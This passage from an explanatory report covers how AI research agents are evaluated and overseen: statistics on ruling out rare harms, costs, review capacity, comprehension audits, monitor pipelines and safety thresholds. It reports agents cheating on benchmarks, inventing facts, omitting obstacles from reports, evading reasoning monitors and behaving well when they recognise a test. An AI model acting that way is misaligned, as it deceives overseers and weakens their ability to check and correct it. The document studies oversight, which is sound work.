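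Comparing two similar agents takes even more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point improvement about 36. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

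An average score can also be stable while results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats with the same model gave nearly the same overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some repeats and failed in others.

### Showing that harm is rare

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

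*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The table's last column uses the average cost per run in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 mostly short runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm | Cost at $3,000 a run | Cost at $1.84 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
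| 5 | 45% | $15,000 | $9 |
| 59 | 5% | $177,000 | $109 |
| 299 | 1% | $897,000 | $550 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about $9 million | about $5,500 |

These prices leave out grading and, for the research runs, GPU time. But model usage cost only about $1,100 for each of the two main shadow evaluations, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $330,000.

Even a limit of 1% may be too high. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 projects a year should expect ten harmful acts. The 299-run test also allows no harmful acts, so an evaluator who wants to allow for one has to plan 473 runs.

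Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, is strong evidence against a 1% rate of harm. It does little to distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate, because a clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore support claims about common harms but not about rare catastrophes.

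### Why real evaluations need more

The formula assumes independent runs drawn from the situations the agent will face in use. Repeating the same few projects breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent does harm every time on one kind of project in ten and never on the others. An evaluator picks five projects at random and runs each 60 times. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the agent does no harm on any of the five. All 300 runs will then be clean, and the formula will give a limit of 1%, though the true rate is 10%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates differences between tasks from chance differences between runs of the same task. More repeats average out only the chance differences.

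Developers' reports often leave out what readers need to apply the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI companies. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task in its Gemini report. None of these counts can be substituted directly for *n* in the formula. A reported 0% without the number of runs is even less useful, since it might be rounded.

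All the runs also use the same model and scaffold, so a single cause can make them all clean. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 299 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one. The limit applies only to projects like those in the test, and real projects may be harder or offer more temptation to misbehave.

A clean record covers only the harms that the evaluator looked for. The evaluator can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure with a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If four types each appeared once in 50 runs, that chance is about 8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this probability that stays valid even if the evaluator checks it after every run.

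Graders also miss some harmful acts, and the judge that Ye and colleagues tested caught only 56% of them. With a judge like that, 299 apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the rate of harm at about 1.8% instead of 1%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 538 runs in total and cost $1.6 million. The judge's catch rate is uncertain, so a careful evaluator would plan for more runs.

The model may also change before the study ends. Running 299 six-day projects ten at a time takes about six months, and the developer will probably have released a successor by then. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so the first and last runs might not test the same system. METR, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may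 delay its results for new models or lead it to skip some.

### What evaluations have cost

The table lists costs from the leaderboard, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), *EarlyEval* (2026), and Kapoor and colleagues' survey of open-world evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
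| Exgentic | A comparison of agent set-ups on the same tasks | $22,000 |
| GAIA, a test of general assistants | One run of the benchmark with an expensive model | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One run of the benchmark with the costliest of three models | Over $2,200 |
| iPhone app | One project | About $1,000 |
| C compiler | One two-week project | About $20,000 |
| Web browser by the coding company Cursor | One week-long project | $10,000 to $50,000 |

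Single projects are rarely repeated because they are expensive. Building the C compiler 59 times, for example, would cost about $1.2 million. Costs also vary with the set-up, and identical tasks in Exgentic cost up to 33 times as much with one agent as with another.

Most of these totals leave out people's time. Pilot runs add to the bill, and two of the five runs by Kirgis and colleagues were pilots. Expert grading may be the larger expense. If a specialist needs two days per paper, 59 papers take 118 working days and 299 take more than two years.

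Reading the logs in full is impractical. A log of 100 million tokens contains roughly 75 million words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to finish it. Much of the text is repeated, and a reader can skip the routine parts, but may then miss errors such as an invented phone number.

### Ways to spend less

**Shorter or fewer tasks.** Shorter tasks save the most money, as the last column of the table of clean runs shows. They can show whether an agent will take a password it finds, but they reveal little about problems that build up slowly, such as an agent forgetting its instructions after several days.

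Running fewer tasks works well for ranking agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and largely preserved the rankings, but predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The method is a poor fit for safety evaluations because it drops easy tasks, where an agent can still do harm.

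Evaluators can also stop testing weak agents early. In successive halving, every agent attempts a few tasks, and the evaluator then spends the remaining money on the most promising agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that this could select a suitable agent on SWE-bench for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent in full. The evaluator learns little about the agents that drop out, including whether they were safer.

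An evaluator can divide a long task into milestones, prepare the files and accounts an agent would have at each one, and test only the next step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such tests can show about a dangerous task. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

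The number of attempts in the record depends on how much progress a failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10, because the agent no longer has to pass all four milestones in a row. Research agents usually keep their code and notes after a failed experiment, so 10 is often the relevant number.

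The calculation also assumes that an agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, which the test can't check. An agent that has worked on a project for three days may have found a shortcut or a password that the prepared files don't contain.

**Testing risky situations more often** can reduce the number of runs a claim needs. Suppose 5% of projects give an agent access to someone else's data, and the harm can happen only in those projects. If 59 runs of such projects show no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 5% for those projects and about 0.25% for all projects. Ordinary sampling would need about 1,200 runs for the same limit, so at $3,000 a run, the targeted test saves more than $3 million. But the 0.25% limit holds only if the evaluator knows what share of projects give such access and the harm can't happen in other projects. The test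 would miss an unexpected harm elsewhere.

A harsher test is not always more informative. Kaur describes a procedure that makes an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One clean run then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a 0.1% rate. If the procedure makes both models misbehave 90% of the time, a clean run provides no evidence either way. Evaluators therefore need to try a stress test on both known safe and known unsafe models, but there are no agreed examples of either among research agents.

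Having a model review the logs is much cheaper than having people do it, though prices vary widely between models. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used, one pass over 200 million tokens would cost $3,000 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the leaderboard, automated review found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. It also found leaked data in one scaffold, which invalidated results that had been expensive to produce.

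An automated reviewer saves money on safety claims only if evaluators know how much it misses. They can estimate this by having people read a random sample of the logs it passed, or by planting violations and counting how many it finds. Planted violations are cheaper to check but may be easier to spot than real ones.

**Pooling public logs.** If 60 groups each publish five runs, they have 300 between them, more than any one group may be able to afford. Kapoor and colleagues have released 2.5 billion tokens of logs from the leaderboard, and EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* describes Every Eval Ever, a common format and shared repository for evaluation results. Pooled runs usually involve different models, scaffolds and permissions, so a clean record applies to the mixture of agents and may not hold for any one of them. Groups may also be less willing to publish runs that went badly,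 which would make the pool look safer than it is. Both problems would largely be solved if the groups agreed in advance to test the same agent and publish every run, but they would have to finish before the model was out of date.

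## How can human oversight be measured as part of the result?

Few groups can afford the hundreds of runs needed to support a strong safety claim, so they rely on people to catch problems that testing missed. A grade for the finished paper doesn't show whether anyone caught them. Two agents may write equally good papers, one after 30 hours of expert correction and the other after three. An evaluation can record this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to delegate a project.

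### Understanding and control

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's work for errors. A manager who can stop an agent at any time but can't follow what it is doing meets only part of this definition, as does a scientist who reads every log but has no authority to change the project.

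The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Chan and colleagues distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools available for checking. A company can have plenty of capacity and still skip reviews to save time or money.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people provide. Agents that write code free researchers to review it, and their logs are far more detailed than human notes. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. If research speeds up, each decision may also have larger consequences, so the need for oversight can grow even when the agents' error rate stays the same.

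There is no agreed way to express the gap as one number, because people disagree about how much delay and expense extra safety is worth. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level.

### When agents produce more than people can check

Review hours are the easiest part of the gap to count. If a group's agents produce 40 outputs a day and a proper review of each takes 90 minutes, the group needs 60 hours of review a day. Five people with two hours each supply 10, so one output in six gets a full review. If they divide their time evenly instead, every output gets 15 minutes, which may be enough to notice a broken chart but probably not a number taken from the wrong experiment.

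Reviewing every output in full would take 30 people at two hours a day each. The group could also decide that only six of the 40 outputs are important enough for a full review, which would take nine hours and fit the time available. This solves the shortage of review time only if the group picks the right six. Whatever selects them, often another AI system, becomes the main check on the other 34.

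These numbers look plausible given how much work agents do at AI companies. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

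That is about 46 hours of agent work for each researcher to keep track of every day. The AI as Normal Technology team spent a hundred hours or more on the shadow evaluations' logs, roughly one hour of reading for every three hours the agents ran. At that rate, a researcher would need 16 hours to read one day of their agents' work. An analysis for publication goes much deeper than everyday supervision, but even a tenth of the effort would take over an hour and a half a day.

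Human code review had also become the constraint on Anthropic's development work by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Five ways to track the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. These five bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Hours that people spend reviewing agents' work | An hour of review may involve little attention |
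| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Where an agent's mistake would matter most, and what checking it received | Staff may understate the AI's role |
| Errors found late | Faults that got past review, by severity and type of review | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
| Incidents | How often agents sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Better detection raises the count, and some agents may evade detection |
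| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval | Approval may be a formality |

Software could measure researcher time by classifying what is on each person's screen, but staff may object to the surveillance, and the software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. A fall in review hours is hard to interpret by itself, because the agents may need less checking or their supervisors may have given up on keeping up with them.

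Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever someone signs off on a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run. The survey would ask whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what oversight the system received. If AI systems take a larger part in such decisions while the number of faults in their work rises, the company has good reason to worry.

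Counting known faults can make a team that doesn't review its work look better than one that does. Suppose two teams each produce 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty. The first team finds 80 of the faults during review and another 15 after release. The second reviews nothing and learns of 20 faults when something breaks. The first team then has 95 faults on record and the second has 20. Recording when each fault was found corrects for this, because it shows that the first team found 84% of its known faults before release and the second found none.

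Comparing outputs by how much review they received can mislead too, because people tend to review the riskiest work most closely. Thoroughly reviewed outputs may therefore have more known faults than the rest. A company can avoid this by choosing outputs at random for a thorough check, regardless of how much review they had before.

The most direct test of human oversight is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Chan and colleagues describe a version in which a company instructs an agent to sabotage experiments in a copy of its real working environment. This measures what the checks can catch, but not how often people use them or whether an agent would attempt sabotage without instructions. Evaluators should also plant careless errors, since these are common in papers written by agents.

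The catch rate matters as much as the share of work reviewed. If the group in the example reviews one output in six, chosen at random, and its reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, they will catch about 10% of all errors. Reporting the share reviewed without the catch rate would make the oversight look much better than it is.

Some of these metrics are much easier to collect than others. Companies already have to decide what their agents may do, so a permission list mainly requires writing those decisions down. Tracing late errors takes the most work because someone has to record which outputs came from an agent, who reviewed them and what later went wrong. Most of the metrics reveal a problem only after it has developed, and outsiders would struggle to verify figures that companies collect about themselves.

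An evaluation of a single project can use a smaller set of records: the human hours spent, each intervention and its cause, and the share of claims that someone traced to the log. A bare count of interventions can mislead, as the iPhone app experiment showed.

### Why human approval may not be a check

Requiring a person to approve every output ensures only that someone clicks "approve". Approval is a check only if the reviewer has access to the relevant evidence, knows how to interpret it and is willing to disagree with the agent.

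Reviewers often lack access to the code and logs, and the shadow evaluations showed that a finished paper may contain no trace of what went wrong during the research. A reviewer can judge from the paper that its conclusion looks doubtful, but usually needs the code and log to find out which experiment went wrong.

The evidence on knowledge comes from people using AI for their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not work significantly faster. An earlier study by Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and felt less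 ownership of them.

These participants were developers, not experienced scientists supervising research agents. Such scientists may start with enough knowledge to spot mistakes, but an agent can easily use a method its supervisor has never tried. A supervisor who learns the method through the agent is in much the same position as the developers. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

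People may also defer to a machine when they could have found the mistake themselves, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less of this bias. Naming someone as a reviewer may therefore achieve little unless they expect to be held accountable for what they approve.

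None of these experiments had people review a research agent's project. In a direct test, researchers would plant the same errors in several projects, give some reviewers only the paper and others the code and logs as well, and compare how many errors each group found. They could also tell half the reviewers in each group to expect to defend their verdicts.

The evidence is better on how closely people review AI-written code in practice. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests from early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. A pull request is a proposed change that someone else can review before it becomes part of a program. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share was probably higher, since much AI use leaves no trace.

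The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. Another person still reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, but the number of review comments per thousand lines reviewed fell to 46% of its 2024 level for these changes and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

These figures suggest that people were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different sets of changes. The pattern fits with fixed review time and a growing amount of code, but it could also have more innocent explanations, such as cleaner code or automated reviewers that make the routine comments first. A company that tracked only the share of changes with a human review would have missed the decline in comments relative to the amount of code.

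Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes in a quarter, typically with automation tools, received less review. About half of their changes had a human reviewer in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%. Among repositories active throughout the period, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the overall drop came from a change in which projects were active. Public projects may also differ from AI companies' private work.

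### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

Companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research. OpenAI counts a research task as a success only if an agent completed it without intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

In a September report, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The report doesn't give the share of uncertain tasks. If a third were uncertain and the rest had a 46% success rate, the rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

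Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. Task selection and better agents probably both contributed, since the models improved a great deal over those months.

Oversight is hard to measure because a task completed "without intervention" may have needed no help, or nobody may have looked at it closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Interventions are also ambiguous. OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report needed at least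 one intervention. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person may step in because they understand the code, or because the program crashed and they want the agent to try again.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models and 29% of those that involved building the environments in which models train or take tests. Reviewers with limited time should probably concentrate on these environments, because a flaw in one can affect every model that trains in it.

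The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth used at least $23,000. These are list prices, not what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and more spending doesn't always mean more output. Still, agent use roughly quadrupled in about two months, and the time available to review the agents' work probably didn't grow nearly as fast.

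OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A 40% cut would reduce the five reviewers in the earlier example to three, who could fully review one output in ten instead of one in six.

Such surveys should be read as rough impressions. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the number of respondents, the wording and level of detail of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate estimates from similar surveys.

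Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first results. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

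Anthropic based this estimate on internal records, including Slack messages, and an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. More than 90% of the work measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

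The 26% is a share of all research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so the two can't be compared. As Bodkin and colleagues note, the definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the work but not to understand it. Internal messages may not show whether the person understood it, since a careful approval and a careless one can look identical on Slack.

Anthropic also disclosed how much of its agents' work reaches a human overseer. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to people.

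Reviewing fifty transcripts a week may be enough if the automated stages rarely miss anything serious, but the disclosed figures don't show how much they miss. A low rate of blocked actions could come from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that is too lenient. Anthropic could distinguish the two by planting violations and publishing the share that each stage catches.

Outside checks of company figures depend on what the company lets evaluators publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument.

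### Testing whether people understand the work

None of these figures measures whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with comprehension audits, in which independent experts question a team about work it has accepted from its agents.

The auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model trains. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to learn the material from scratch. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why it took this form, what it depends on and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also point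 out anything they learned only after approving the work.

How much they need to know depends on the topic:

| Depth | Topics | What the team must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Explain decisions, trade-offs and likely failures in detail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Explain how the results came about and discuss anomalies |
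| Limited | Model internals, root causes of a model's behaviour | Know no more than the field generally does |

Each important point needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but nobody has to know everything. The limited tier exists because even experts can't fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and every team would fail without it.

A team can fail an audit because of a single critical gap in understanding. It must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. Gaps in less critical areas lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. If failures recur, the company suspends the unit's right to release anything, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force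 during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline for a failed audit, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

This would give a company a clear point at which to stop, unlike Chan and colleagues' metrics. Someone who learns that review hours have fallen by 20% still has to decide whether that is too much. With an audit, that decision is made in advance, although the auditors have to judge which gaps are critical.

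The audits are also fairly cheap. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would work around 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150, excluding the work of giving the auditors access. At $200 an hour, the pilot would cost $230,000, roughly the list price of one day's agent use by 96 median OpenAI researchers. A delayed model release could cost far more, and a company under pressure from competitors would have a strong reason to weaken the rules.

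If teams would fail 10% of audits, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If all 22 passed, a true failure rate of up to about 13% would remain plausible. A sample this small can reveal a widespread loss of understanding but will probably miss a problem in one small team. For the thousands of contributions that are never audited, the main benefit would have to come from people preparing in case they are chosen. The 1996 experiment on accountability supports this idea, but it is old and concerned a different kind of work.

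Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company. The grading rules are untested, and two auditors might disagree about whether the same answer shows adequate understanding. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot to reach at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. They acknowledge that finding no gaps in a pilot could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the audits couldn't detect a lack of understanding. A pilot could help distinguish these explanations by including a few sessions in which people defend work they had no part in, since the audit would be measuring fluency if they passed too.

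Qualified auditors may be hard to find, since they need to know the field as well as the people they question do, and many would depend on the company for access or income. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', which would remove one practical obstacle, but neither commitment includes tests of staff understanding.

Even a well-run audit can't replace an expert's grade, because it would not establish that the research is right. The grading rules separate errors of scientific judgement from failures of comprehension, so a supervisor who could explain how the TabPFN agent went from a few failed signals to its sweeping conclusion might pass the audit, even though the paper received a "strong reject".

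Evaluators could use the interview in much smaller projects, without the power to block releases. Before grading an agent's paper, they could spend half an hour questioning the person who supervised the agent. For the personality run, they might ask why the agent dropped two of its three methods after five hours, what its word counts measured, and which results came from subagents. A supervisor who had only read the finished PDF would struggle to answer the first and third questions.

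## What do proposed standards, company frameworks and laws ask for?

There is no common standard for reporting on research agents, so an evaluator who wants to record human hours or interventions has to invent a format. Researchers proposed three partial standards in 2026. AI companies and governments have rules too, but these mostly concern catastrophic risk and require little of the information that would show whether an agent's research is sound.

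### Three proposals from researchers

In May, Kapoor and colleagues published six recommendations based on their iPhone app experiment and a survey of similar projects. Evaluators should state which ability they are testing and what a success would show. They should also record when, why and how people step in, publish and analyse the logs, have a second agent watch the run live, do trial runs first, and report the cost. Almost every project in the survey lacked a clear claim, a record of interventions, public logs or a report covering both cost and capability.

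The C compiler experiment shows why the claim matters. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Both could be right, because it was unclear which standard the experiment was meant to test. The advice on live monitoring comes partly from AI Village, a project in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

In August, Ding and colleagues published a checklist for people reviewing papers about research agents. A link to a code repository counts as evidence only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. A novelty check has to name the literature searched and include a sample that someone verified independently. The checklist also calls for the source and tuning budget of each baseline, a reviewer separate from the system that produced the claim, and hypotheses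 timestamped before the experiments. In the personality run, such a timestamp would have shown readers that the agent set out to demonstrate an effect and later made its absence the finding.

In October, Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard record of the scaffold. It has twelve required fields for each release, such as tools, memory, sandbox and permissions. Another three are required for each run, covering the starting configuration, every important change and the final state. For each change, the record gives the old and new settings, who requested and authorised it, and how long it lasted. Judging by public documentation, Claude Code does not produce any of the three run records automatically, though they can be partly reconstructed from its session logs.

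They justify the record by how much scaffolds affect results. In a test with 169 software tasks, for example, a set of scaffold changes raised the number the same model solved from 43 to 72.

| What to report | Kapoor and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Yes | No | No |
| Human involvement | Every intervention and its cause | Points where people take part | Actions that need approval, and who authorised changes |
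| Record of the run | Published logs | Seeds or full traces | Changes to the scaffold |
| Live monitoring | Yes | No | Description of any checks in place |
| Cost | Yes | No | Time and resource limits only |
| Repeated attempts | Success rates, where feasible | Number of attempts and how the developer chose among them | No |
| Novelty and fair baselines | No | Yes | No |
| Sandbox and permissions | No | No | Yes |
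| Rate of harmful acts | No | No | No |
| Hours of human checking | No | No | No |

All three proposals cover human involvement and some record of the run, but their requirements differ. Ding and colleagues want a list of the points where people take part, which 88% of the systems they examined already provide. A developer could comply by writing that a person chooses the topic and approves each step, without disclosing that someone had rescued the run ten times. Kapoor and colleagues' version would reveal the rescues. Gertler and colleagues' record leaves out ordinary tool calls, so it would not show that an agent had invented a phone number.

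None of the proposals asks for an upper limit on the rate of harm, the number of runs that gave the agent a chance to do harm, or the share of errors that reviewers catch. They also don't set a minimum number of runs. Only Kapoor and colleagues ask for the total cost, which all eight agent papers in the twelve-paper audit omitted.

Each proposal's purpose partly explains its gaps. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, mainly want to know what an agent can do at its best. Combining the three proposals would fill many of the gaps, but not those in the last two rows of the table.

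Adoption is voluntary, and companies may treat the details of their scaffolds as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues think disclosure is most likely if leaderboards require it for a listing and large buyers require it for a purchase. They also want the record kept where the agent can't edit it and checked against independent observations. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and nobody has shown that the same fields work well for other kinds of research.

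### How much research ability triggers action?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names levels of AI research ability at which the company will take extra precautions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets one level at AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and another at models that could do the work of any Google AI development team at about the same total cost. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" level at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its "Critical" level is AI that can improve itself through fully automated research.

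thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model at the High level. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and further checks of the model's alignment. It also found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model that reached the threshold is therefore also harder to supervise in some respects than the one before it.

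*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet its threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make, or expect to make, as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

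On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the disclosure covered the company's overall direction.

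The best public evidence on the pace of Anthropic's AI development comes from METR, where a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

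*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7.

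A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to such an uncertain quantity. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. If a company normally gains 10 points a year on a capability index, a factor of 1.97 means 19.7 points instead of the 20 points for a factor of two. No benchmark can reliably measure a difference that small, so the company has to use its judgement.

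Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, something else must be limiting progress, which is only about twice as fast, but they may be overestimating the gains. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress.

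Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence of whether agents can do good open-ended research. But Anthropic could reach its threshold for extra precautions without agents that can do such research. A company may therefore need those precautions well before its agents can write papers that experts would accept.

It makes sense to count expectations, because by the time benchmarks establish a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not give the expected acceleration, its timing or the models involved, and METR lists forecasts among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions partly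 on safety grounds, arguing that faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks that worry METR.

Some researchers doubt that a precise threshold can work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent objected that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Construct validity is a problem for thresholds as well as benchmarks. But a vague threshold lets a company decide for itself whether it has reached it, and even Anthropic's fairly exact threshold left plenty of room for judgement.

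### What happens at the threshold

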